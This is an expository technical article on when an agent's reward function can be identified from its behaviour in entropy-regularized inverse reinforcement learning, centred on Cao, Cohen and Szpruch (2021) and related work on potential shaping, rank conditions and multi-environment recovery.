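# When behaviour identifies a reward: Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) on entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning

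## What a single observed policy reveals about the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer fixes the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives some typical cases: an economist watches workers choose between job offers and wants their utility function, a health researcher wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer wants a reward that makes a car drive the way expert drivers do.

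Many rewards fit the same behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly which ones do when the agent's objective includes a bonus for acting randomly.

Any reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour is enough to imitate it in its current environment, but predicting what it will do in a different environment requires the right reward. Cao and colleagues motivate this with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model fitted to people's decisions under one set of rules will give misleading forecasts of their decisions under another. People re-optimize when the rules change, so the forecaster has to know what they are optimizing.

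### Why plain optimal behaviour is nearly uninformative

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability of moving to each state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward f(s,a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In the plain version, the agent maximizes only the expected sum of discounted rewards.

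Such an agent typically settles on one best action in each state. An observer learns which action is best and gets no hint of the margin. The observer cannot even rule out that the reward is constant, since then every action is optimal, including the ones on record. Another reward that always fits pays the same positive amount for the observed action in every state and zero for everything else. (Cao and colleagues let that amount be any positive number in each state separately, which is too generous: an agent would walk out of a state that pays a penny to reach one that pays a fortune.)

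This problem was already known in 2021. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal control behaviour, and Stuart Russell described the general problem as ill-posed in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and named this degeneracy as a key issue. They proposed picking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives most clearly, but there is no particular reason to think the agent's real reward has this property.

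### What the entropy bonus adds

The agents that Cao and colleagues study have a second source of payoff. At every step they collect λ times the entropy of their own choice probabilities. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the choice is certain and largest when the agent spreads its choices evenly, and the weight λ sets how much that randomness is worth. The agent maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ ( f(sₜ,aₜ) − λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

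Let v(s) be the value function: the total discounted reward plus entropy bonus that the agent expects from state s onward if it behaves optimally. Taking action a in state s is then worth

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s')],

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. So in each state the agent faces a small one-step problem. It chooses probabilities m(a) to maximize Σ m(a)Q(s,a) − λ Σ m(a) log m(a). Set the derivative with respect to each m(a) to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and m(a) comes out proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). This is the softmax rule. The maximum itself is v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so the normalizing constant is exp(v(s)/λ), and taking logs gives

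λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s')] − v(s).  (1)

With entropy regularization, every action has positive probability. As λ falls toward zero, the agent approaches an unregularized optimizer, and as λ grows, its choices become more uniform. The odds between two actions in the same state give the difference in their values: λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). An action that the agent takes twice as often as another is worth λ log 2 more to it, including all future consequences. But v(s) cancels out of that comparison, so the odds within a state carry no information about how much better it is to be in one state than in another, and the whole identification problem comes from this missing information.

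Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ exactly. If the agent can get from any state to any other, an observer who watches forever could in principle learn the first two by counting how often the agent takes each action and where each action leads, because these frequencies converge to the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues offer no such procedure for γ and λ, so the observer must be given them. Multiplying f, v and λ by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who did not know λ would not know the scale of the reward either.

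### The theorem, and two agents who look alike

Equation (1) has two unknowns, the reward and the value function, and Theorem 1 of the paper settles how they relate. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function v on the states whatsoever. Then exactly one reward has π as its optimal policy and v as its value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s).  (2)

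The observer can choose any v, and each choice gives a different reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each v(s).

A world with two states, A and B, illustrates this. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other, and both actions always work. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the observer finds that the agent picks each action half the time in both states. Since log ½ = −0.693, equation (2) gives the following rewards for two guesses at the value function.

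| State and action | Leads to | Flat reward: v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | Tilted reward: v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | −0.693 | −0.593 |
| A, move | B | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, stay | B | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B, move | A | −0.693 | −1.593 |

An agent with the flat reward is indifferent to everything. It loses 0.693 per step and gains the same amount as an entropy bonus, so its value is zero in both states. An agent with the tilted reward has preferences. It earns 0.9 more by leaving A than by staying there, and 0.9 less by leaving B than by staying there.

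Yet the agent behaves identically. At A, staying is worth −0.593 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.307, and moving is worth 0.307 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.307. Moving earns 0.9 more immediate reward, but the discounted value of being at B is 0.9 lower than that of being at A. At B, staying is worth −0.693 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.693, and moving is worth −1.593 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.693. Since the two actions are tied in each state, the softmax rule chooses each half the time, and the values of A and B come out at 1 and 0, matching those used in the calculation.

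Suppose the door out of A jams, so that "move" at A leaves the agent where it is. The flat-reward agent still chooses evenly. For the tilted-reward agent, the two actions at A now lead to the same place and differ only by 0.9 in immediate reward, so it picks "move" 71% of the time. Its behaviour also changes at B, even though the actions there work as before, because A is now a much better state to be in. From B, it now heads to A 68% of the time. An analyst who had settled on the flat reward would have forecast 50% in both states, which is a small example of the Lucas critique.

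One of the two free numbers in this example never affects what the agent does, because raising v by the same amount in both states adds the same constant to every reward. The forecast depended on the other number, the gap between v(A) and v(B).

In a larger version run on a computer, Cao and colleagues drew a random reward and random transition probabilities for 10 states and 5 actions and computed the optimal policy with γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They then ran an optimizer from six random starting points to find a reward and a value function that would reproduce that policy. The results matched the policy to within errors on the order of 10⁻⁴ but did not recover the true reward, because the policy left 10 of the reward's 50 numbers free. More data would not have helped, since the optimizer already had the exact policy.

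### Why every value function works

Half of the theorem follows from rearranging equation (1), which leaves only one candidate for f given π and v. The other half is that, for any v we put into equation (2), an agent with the resulting reward has v as its value function. The paper proves this as follows.

1. Let V be the true optimal value function for the reward in (2). It satisfies V(s) = λ log Σ exp((f(s,a) + γE[V(s')])/λ). Substitute (2) for f, and write g = (V − v)/λ for the scaled gap between the true value function and the chosen one. The equation becomes exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]), where the sum runs over actions.

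2. Go to the state where g is smallest. The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, and by Jensen's inequality that is at least the exponential of the average. The average in question is γ times a weighted mean of values of g, which cannot be lower than γ min g. So min g ≥ γ min g. Because γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative.

3. Go to the state where g is largest. Jensen's inequality, applied this time to the expectation over next states, bounds the right-hand side from above by exp(γ max g). So max g ≤ γ max g, and max g cannot be positive.

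4. Hence g is zero everywhere and V = v. Equation (1) then returns the policy π.

The argument requires γ < 1, because with γ = 1 any constant g would satisfy the equation in step 1. A shorter proof uses a fact that Kang proves for λ = 1: the equation for V in step 1 has only one bounded solution, because each application of its right-hand side shrinks the distance between two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ. Direct substitution shows that v solves this equation, so V = v.

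### How the fitting rewards differ from one another

Take two rewards that fit the same policy, f₁ with value function v₁ and f₂ with value function v₂, and subtract. The log-policy term drops out. Writing Φ for v₁ − v₂,

f₂(s,a) − f₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this operation as potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer picks some function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Along any path the additions telescope, so the discounted total changes by −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. In the two-state world, the tilted reward is the flat one plus shaping with Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = 0. So for an entropy-regularized agent in a known environment, the observer can identify the reward only up to potential shaping. (Strictly, the observer can identify it only up to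 shaping in expectation. If the reward can also depend on the next state, behaviour in one environment depends only on the reward's average over next states.) Cao and colleagues note that the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar had a similar result in 2002, with a different source of randomness in the agent's choices.

Cao and colleagues seem to contradict this when they remark that shaping potentials do not describe the space of all rewards that correspond to a given policy when the transitions are fixed. But the subtraction above shows that they do, once one averages over next states.

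The remark is right for agents with no entropy bonus, which are the agents Ng and colleagues dealt with. If such an agent always stays at A, it will still stay when its reward for moving out of A is cut by 10, or by 1,000, even though no choice of Φ can produce that change. An entropy-regularized agent would respond to the same cut by moving less often, and the observer would notice. Ng and colleagues did prove a converse, that only shaping preserves optimal policies, but according to the course notes *Reward Shaping* it rests on an assumption that the transition dynamics are "complete". For one fixed task the set of harmless changes is larger, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), by Joar Skalse and co-authors, fully characterizes it.

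### Which reward an algorithm returns

An IRL algorithm that outputs a single reward must choose one member of this family, explicitly or not. Cao and colleagues examined this choice in maximum-entropy IRL, a large group of methods from the past two decades. These methods assume that the probability of a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities times the exponential of its summed reward. This matches the trajectory distribution of an entropy-regularized agent if λ = 1 and the value function v is the same in every state. Such an agent has no reason to prefer one next state over another, so Cao and colleagues conclude that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator.

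In their appendix, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analyse guided cost learning, a 2016 algorithm of this type by Finn, Levine and Abbeel. They consider a variant in which the estimated reward may change over time and the supply of trajectories is large. This variant recovers Q(s,a) − v(s), up to a constant at each time step. By equation (1), that is λ log π(a|s), the observed policy in another notation. It equals the true reward only if the agent's value function is the same in every state. In the two-state world, such a method would return the flat reward even if the agent's real reward were the tilted one, and the analyst would be wrong about the jammed door.

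"Myopic" describes the reward these methods return better than it describes their assumptions. According to the same appendix, when transitions are deterministic, the maximum-entropy trajectory model is consistent with an entropy-regularized agent who plans ahead. In that case, a method can model the agent correctly and still return the flat reward, because nothing in the data distinguishes that reward from the others that fit.

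Some recent work uses an explicit rule to choose one reward from the shaping family. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalization. These rules make the output reproducible, but they provide no evidence that the agent has the chosen reward.

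### Continuous states and finite data

The 2021 theorem covers finitely many states and actions. Cao and colleagues expected it to carry over to continuous problems with some technical care, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for very general state and action spaces, such as the positions and motor commands of a robot. Their setting has a finite horizon and bounded rewards. They prove that adding a function h to the reward leaves the distribution of the agent's trajectories unchanged exactly when h is a potential-shaping term plus, possibly, changes at state-action pairs that the agent encounters with probability zero. Such changes hardly matter in a small finite world where the agent visits everything, but in a continuous world any single point has probability zero under most policies, so observing the agent cannot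 reveal the reward there. They also adopt the word "myopic" for the reward λ log π(a|s), and show that the policy π is optimal for it with a value of zero in every state.

They also consider an observer who does not know the policy exactly and has only n recorded trajectories. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they show that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, provided that no combination of the features amounts to a shaping term. This condition again ignores pairs that the agent never meets. If some combination does amount to a shaping term, the weights can shift along it without affecting the trajectories, so more recordings will not determine them.

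## Recovering the reward from two environments or two discount factors

An action's immediate reward cannot be distinguished from the discounted value of the states that follow by observing a single policy. Changing the discount factor changes how much future states count, and changing the transition probabilities changes which states are likely to follow, but neither changes the immediate reward. Observing a second policy that is optimal for the same reward after either change can therefore distinguish the two.

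### The two-state world with a less patient agent

Suppose a second agent in the two-state world has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the reward is the flat one, its options are equally good, so it still picks each one half the time.

Under the tilted reward, heading to A gives 0.9 less immediate reward than heading to B, from either state. Being at A is still worth 1 more than being at B, because heading to either destination gives 1 more reward when the agent starts from A. The patient agent discounts that advantage to 0.9, which exactly cancels the immediate loss. The new agent discounts it to 0.5, so its log-odds of heading to A are −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, and it goes there 40% of the time.

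The observer can work backwards from the two agents' choices to the reward. If Δ is the unknown gap v(A) − v(B), the first agent's even odds imply that heading to A gives 0.9Δ less immediate reward than heading to B. The gap is also Δ for the second agent, so its log-odds of heading to A must be −0.9Δ + 0.5Δ = −0.4Δ. Observed log-odds of −0.4 therefore give Δ = 1, the tilted reward, and log-odds of zero give Δ = 0, the flat reward.

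The jammed door would have worked too, since the odds between the two actions at A then show the difference in immediate reward alone.

### The value-distinguishing condition and Theorem 2

For the general case, mark everything that belongs to the second agent with a tilde. Equation (2) gives the reward in terms of each agent's policy and value function, and the reward is the same for both, so the two expressions must be equal. Rearranging gives

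λ log[π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)] = γE[v(s')] − v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s')] + ṽ(s).  (3)

(As printed, the paper's equation 9 omits the tilde on the second value function inside the expectation.) The observer knows the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is linear in the unknowns, the values of v and ṽ in each state. With n states and k actions, there are n × k equations in 2n unknowns.

Any two solutions of a linear system differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the known side. Here that means a pair of functions w and w̃ with

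w(s) − γE[w(s')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s')] for every state and action.  (4)

Constant functions always satisfy (4), with w = c and w̃ = c(1 − γ)/(1 − γ̃). Cao and colleagues call a pair of MDPs *value-distinguishing* if (4) implies that at least one of w and w̃ is constant. They prove in Theorem 2 that, for such a pair, the reward consistent with both policies either does not exist or is identifiable up to a constant.

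Any two solutions of (3) differ by a pair satisfying (4), so one of the two value functions, v or ṽ, can shift only by a constant. If it is v, replacing v with v + c in equation (2) raises every reward by (1 − γ)c and changes nothing else. If it is ṽ, the second agent's version of (2) likewise shows that the reward can change only by a constant.

Each side of (4) is a potential-shaping term, the left for the first environment and the right for the second. A change to the reward leaves both policies unchanged only if it is a shaping term in both environments. In a value-distinguishing pair, the only such changes are constants.

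Observing two policies can also show that the model is wrong. By Theorem 1, some reward fits any single policy that gives every action positive probability, so one such policy can never contradict the model, but two may have no reward in common. For example, if the patient agent in the two-state world chose evenly, and the less patient one headed for A 40% of the time from A and 60% of the time from B, no common reward would explain both. The test can still miss a wrong assumption. An observer who wrongly took the second discount factor to be 0.6 would find no contradiction in the original data, and would infer a gap of 1.33 when the true gap is 1.

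### A rank test, and why two discount factors may not be enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated the condition in terms of the rank of a matrix. Let T_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I the identity matrix. The matrix has one block of rows for each action, with I − γT_a on the left and I − γ̃T̃_a on the right. It has 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. Its rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because it always sends one direction, which comes from constants, to zero. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank equals 2|S| − 1.

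This rank condition is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition, and Rolland and colleagues present it mainly as easier to check. That advantage is modest, since Cao and colleagues had already noted that their definition concerns the invertibility of a linear system. Rolland and colleagues add more by proving that the condition is necessary and by giving a matrix form that is easy to extend. With three experts, for example, the correspondingly larger matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

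One extension concerns two agents in the same environment with different discount factors. Equation (4) then becomes

w − w̃ = T_a(γw − γ̃w̃) for every action a.

Call the function in brackets u. The left-hand side does not involve the action, so the expected value of u at the next state must be the same whatever the agent does. If only constant functions have this property, then u is constant, so w − w̃ is constant, and from these two facts so are w and w̃. If some non-constant u has it, solving the two equations for w and w̃ produces a non-constant pair. So the reward is identifiable if and only if the differences T₁ − T₂, T₁ − T₃ and so on, stacked over the actions, have rank |S| − 1. (The same condition decides whether one policy is enough when the reward depends only on the state.)

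In other words, the agent must be able to influence the expected value of every feature of the next state. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions where this condition fails. From the first state, one action leads to the three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the other with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From each of the other two states, the choice of action also changes the probabilities of reaching the first two states but not the third. The stacked differences have rank 1 where 2 is needed, and the full matrix has rank 4 where 5 is needed, for any two discount factors.

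Theorem 2 requires a value-distinguishing pair, whether the reward is recovered from two discount factors or from two environments. The abstract of the 2021 paper describes recovery "under two distinct discount factors, or under sufficiently different environments", which reads as if only the environments had to differ sufficiently.

Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors suffice in a one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem, where the reward is quadratic and the next state is a constant plus μ_s times the state plus μ_a times the action, with Gaussian noise. One policy determines the linear coefficients of the reward only up to a shift along a line with direction (γμ_s − 1, γμ_a), and changing γ changes that direction. (The paper prints γμ_s + 1, but expanding its derivation gives a minus sign.) The result also requires μ_a to be nonzero, because if the action never affects the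 state's mean, the direction is the same for every γ.

### Rewards that no number of experts reveals

Suppose the state includes the weather, and the agent receives a bonus on sunny days whatever it does. Its actions do not affect the weather, so the bonus adds the same expected amount to every option, and the agent's choices do not reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem arises with any exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value. Watching more experts does not help, even if each lives in a different climate, because the bonus is a shaping term in every climate. It equals h today minus γ times the expected h tomorrow, where h is the total discounted bonus that the agent can expect given the current weather and the climate.

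This is a serious limitation in economics, where prices, demand and productivity often change regardless of what the agent does. It does little harm to prediction as long as the agent still cannot influence the variable. The hidden bonus would matter if, for example, the agent could move somewhere sunnier.

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to recover the full reward. Rolland and colleagues say that two environments *generalize* to a third if every reward that fits the first two experts also produces optimal behaviour in the third. To test this, they add the third environment to the matrix, which introduces |S| new unknowns for its value function. If the first two environments generalize, the rank rises by exactly |S|. If it rises by more, an expert in the third environment would narrow down the reward further, and some reward that fits the first two experts gives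 the wrong policy there.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that a reward recovered from behaviour at two discount factors in one environment also gives the correct behaviour at any third discount factor if some action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. No action in the three-state example has this property, and the remaining ambiguity in the reward affects behaviour at a third discount factor.

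### Experiments with exact policies

Cao and colleagues repeated their 10-state experiment with two policies, the original one optimal for γ = 0.95 and a new one optimal for γ = 0.25, and looked for one reward that would reproduce both. They used the same six random starting points and 2,000 steps of the Adam optimizer. This time the runs consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about ten times smaller than with one policy, and Cao and colleagues attribute them to the optimizer.

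Cao, Cohen and Szpruch did not check whether their two problems were value-distinguishing. The problems very probably were, since Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. But random transition tables are a lenient test, because they have none of the structure that causes failures.

Rolland and colleagues also tested more structured environments. The first was a grid of 100 squares in which a step to a random neighbouring square sometimes replaces the agent's move. Two experts with discount factor γ = 0.9 were enough to recover the reward up to a constant when the probability of a random step was 0.4 for one and 0.2 for the other. Two experts with the same probability of a random step but different discount factors were also enough.

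They then added wind that pushes the agent an extra step in a random direction. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is no longer identifiable. Adding experts who faced different wind distributions still narrowed the set of possible rewards, but only up to the fourth expert. A reward that fitted those four experts also gave the right policy under a new wind distribution. They conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions.

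Rolland and colleagues' last example is a model of corporate investment named after the economists Strebulaev and Whited. A firm decides how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity shock that it cannot influence. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. Two firms facing different volatility gave a rank of only 552, but the reward recovered from them still generalized to a third firm whose shocks were at least fifteen times as volatile.

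Cao, Cohen and Szpruch next assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, capital after depreciation, and investment. This added three unknown weights to the system, whose rank was then 803, the maximum possible. The observer can therefore recover the weights exactly, with no free constant, because no combination of the three quantities is constant.

Rolland and colleagues note that the rank conditions still apply when another strongly convex function replaces entropy, although the observer will compute a different reward. The conditions do not apply to an agent that always takes its best action, or to one that does so except for occasional random moves.

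### When the policies and transitions are estimates

The rank test gives only a yes or a no, but working with real data requires a more graded measure. Cao and colleagues remark that the stability of their result depends on the ratio of the linear system's largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constants.) If the ratio is large, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

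In the two-state world with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the second agent's log-odds shifts the estimated gap Δ by 0.025. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the reward is still identifiable according to the rank test, but the same error shifts the gap by 1, the whole difference between the flat reward and the tilted one.

A further problem is that sampling noise in estimated transition probabilities tends to raise the rank of a matrix, so a pair of environments that cannot identify the reward may appear to pass. Suppose each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm. Rolland and colleagues show that the true matrix passes if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is about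 3ε. The number of samples needed to reach a given ε grows as 1/ε².

This guards against errors in the transitions but not in the policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that errors in the policies can lead an observer who passes the rank test to get the reward exactly backwards. In its example, the agent earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other, with γ = 0.9. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. The same is true in the second, except that one action in the unrewarded state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β.

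The rank condition holds for every positive β. But when β is tiny, both experts choose almost evenly, and the negative of the true reward fits their behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. By equation (1), if β is 0.01, the expert takes the unhelpful action about 49.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% under the negated reward. Telling the two rewards apart would take tens of thousands of observed choices. In a new environment where the agent's choices matter, an agent trained on the negated reward earns about 4.81 less than the optimum in total discounted reward and entropy bonus.

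Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose using principal angles instead of the yes-or-no rank test. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace in the space of rewards. The rank test determines whether two such subspaces share anything besides constants, and the principal angles between them measure how close they are to sharing more. If the angles are large enough, a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal will produce nearly optimal behaviour under any transition probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a guarantee for a single expert, but it covers only small changes to the environment in which the expert was observed.

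### Choosing the environments

If the observer can decide where to watch the agent, poorly matched pairs are avoidable. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this situation five years before the two-policy theorem, for an agent with no entropy bonus and a reward that depends only on the state. If the observer can set the transition probabilities at will, they show how to find the reward with a series of simple choices:

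1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay in its state forever or move to the other one of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two pays more. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so a knockout tournament finds the best and worst states in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying for good and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Raise or lower α until the agent is close to indifferent. That value of α fixes the state's reward relative to the best and the worst.

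With d states, this finds every reward to within ε, up to a shift and a change of scale, after a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). The scale can't be determined because an agent with no entropy bonus behaves the same if all its rewards double. The observer needs many carefully designed environments because watching an agent that always takes its best action reveals the answer to only one yes-or-no question per state. In Theorem 2, the observer learns more from each state by seeing the odds with which an entropy-regularized agent chooses its actions, so two environments are typically enough, and they need not be specially designed.

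Few observers have such freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed set of environments. They prove that repeatedly choosing the environment guaranteed to shrink the set of possible rewards the most is close to the best strategy. They tested this on 10 × 10 mazes in which the observer could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best single-maze method still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5.

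Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the menu problem to entropy-regularized experts and finite data. Their learner first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough, it requests them wherever they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. After n rounds, the worst loss from using the learned reward in any environment on the menu shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This rate does not depend on the size of the menu, although the proven bound on the length of the first phase does. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

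The same idea works when the environment is another player. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader, such as a ranger patrol, commits to a strategy and a follower, such as a poacher, responds with softmax choices. They prove that a leader who only watches the follower respond to one fixed strategy can end up with a poor plan, however long it watches. A leader that varies its strategy to learn about the follower can reduce its loss in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. These results cover one-shot games, and the paper leaves games with several states as an open problem.

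## Recovering the reward from one environment by restricting it

An observer who can watch the agent in only one environment must assume something about the reward to recover it. A single policy leaves one number free for each state, the value v(s), so an assumption is strong enough if it fixes v up to a constant. The observer can test only some assumptions against the agent's behaviour, because the others fit any behaviour.

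### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the agent earns its reward for being in a state, whatever it does there. Equation (2) must then give the same number for every action. Picking a reference action a₀ and subtracting gives

λ log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] = γE[v(s') | s,a] − γE[v(s') | s,a₀].  (5)

If the reward doesn't depend on the action, the agent can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues states that an action-independent reward fits the policy if and only if some v solves (5) for every state and action. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) equations in n unknowns, and adding a constant to v leaves the equations unchanged, so they have no solution for most policies. For those cases, they suggest a least-squares solution, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

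In the two-state world, equation (5) requires the odds of heading to A to be the same from both states. An agent that heads to A 60% of the time from A and 40% of the time from B fails this test. An agent that always chooses evenly passes, and the observer concludes that v(A) = v(B) and the reward is flat. The agent with the tilted reward also passes, but its reward depends on its actions, so that conclusion is wrong for it.

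Corollary 3 uses the differences between the transition matrix of a₀ and those of the other actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constant vectors are the only vectors that every one of these differences maps to zero. The same rank condition applies to two discount factors.

Fu, Luo and Levine gave a condition of this kind in 2018 for adversarial IRL, an algorithm that trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions from a learner's and extracts a reward from that classifier. They wanted rewards that carry over to new circumstances. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment in which Fu and his co-authors disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, but one trained on the recovered reward developed a new way of crawling.

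Fu and his co-authors require all states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues object that Fu and his co-authors did not state precisely how the condition depends on the choice of action, and that on some readings it is too weak. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice from which an observer could learn.

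Corollary 4 gives a corrected version. Linkage is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Linkage fails, for example, if every action leads from a day state to a night state or the reverse. A bonus of c by day and a penalty of c/γ by night then cancel over each day and the following night, whatever the agent does, so its behaviour does not reveal them.

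The algorithm needs more than this. Kang shows that even if training reaches its exact optimum, the classifier yields only log π(a|s), which the observer could have estimated by counting choices. Recovering the reward from log π(a|s) requires that the reward depend only on the state, that the states be linked, and that the transitions be deterministic. When transitions are random, the algorithm uses one sampled next state in place of the average in equation (1). Even if this is corrected, the transitions must still satisfy the condition in Corollary 3, which Kang calls completeness.

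### A constant reward and a deadline

Now let the reward depend on the action again, but suppose the agent makes only T decisions and then collects a known terminal reward g(s). Its policy depends on how much time is left. If the reward stays the same throughout, the changes in policy over time help identify it, much as a change of discount factor does.

Suppose an agent makes two decisions in the two-state world with the tilted reward, γ = 0.9 and no terminal reward. At the second decision, only immediate rewards matter, so the agent heads to A 29% of the time. At the first, it also takes into account that being at A will be worth 1 more than being at B, so it chooses evenly. An agent with the flat reward would choose evenly both times.

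In the general case, let v(s) be the agent's value at its last decision. The policy at that decision gives the reward as λ log π(a|s) − γE[g(s')] + v(s), so only v is missing. Cao and colleagues work back from the deadline along a fixed sequence of actions and obtain

V₀(s₀) = Σ N(s)v(s) + known terms,  (6)

where V₀(s₀) is the agent's value at the start and N(s) is the expected discounted number of decisions that it makes in state s under that sequence. The left-hand side is the same for every sequence, so each sequence supplies one equation about v. The result depends on two properties:

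- *Full access* means that, from the starting state, the agent could be in any of the states when it makes its last decision.
- *Full action-rank* means that the possible sequences of actions produce n linearly independent lists of visit counts N.

If a problem has full access, its reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if it also has full action-rank (Theorem 4). Full access, at the observed horizon or a longer one, is necessary for identifiability (Theorem 3). The world of days and nights never has full access, because the number of steps taken determines whether it is day or night.

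Cao and colleagues illustrate this with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. With seven decisions and no discounting, these are three of the possible routes from A:

| Route | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The rows are linearly independent and the agent can end up in any state, so the reward is identifiable, even though the agent has a real choice only at A. The horizon of seven comes from Corollary 1, which covers deterministic problems. If two cycles through the starting state have lengths R and R' with no common factor, and the agent can reach every state within d steps, then any horizon of at least d + RR' is long enough. Here the cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and d is 1.

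Seven is more than this example needs. Five decisions are enough, but four are not, because every four-decision route visits A exactly twice. A bonus for being at A would then never affect a choice. (With discounting, four would be enough, since the agent would also care when it visited A.)

After Cao, Cohen and Szpruch released their first preprint, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) published *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward in deterministic problems, and efficient algorithms for testing them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch then extended the analysis to random transitions and to any known terminal reward. Their Corollary 2 extends the conditions of Corollary 1 to random transitions, provided that each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

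In practice this method needs many episodes, because the observer must estimate a separate policy for each time step. Far from the deadline, an agent that discounts the future behaves almost the same from one step to the next, so most of the information comes from the last few decisions.

### Rewards that change over time

If the reward may change at every step, each step has its own free value function. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) deal with this by choosing the simplest reward that fits, under one of two definitions of simplicity.

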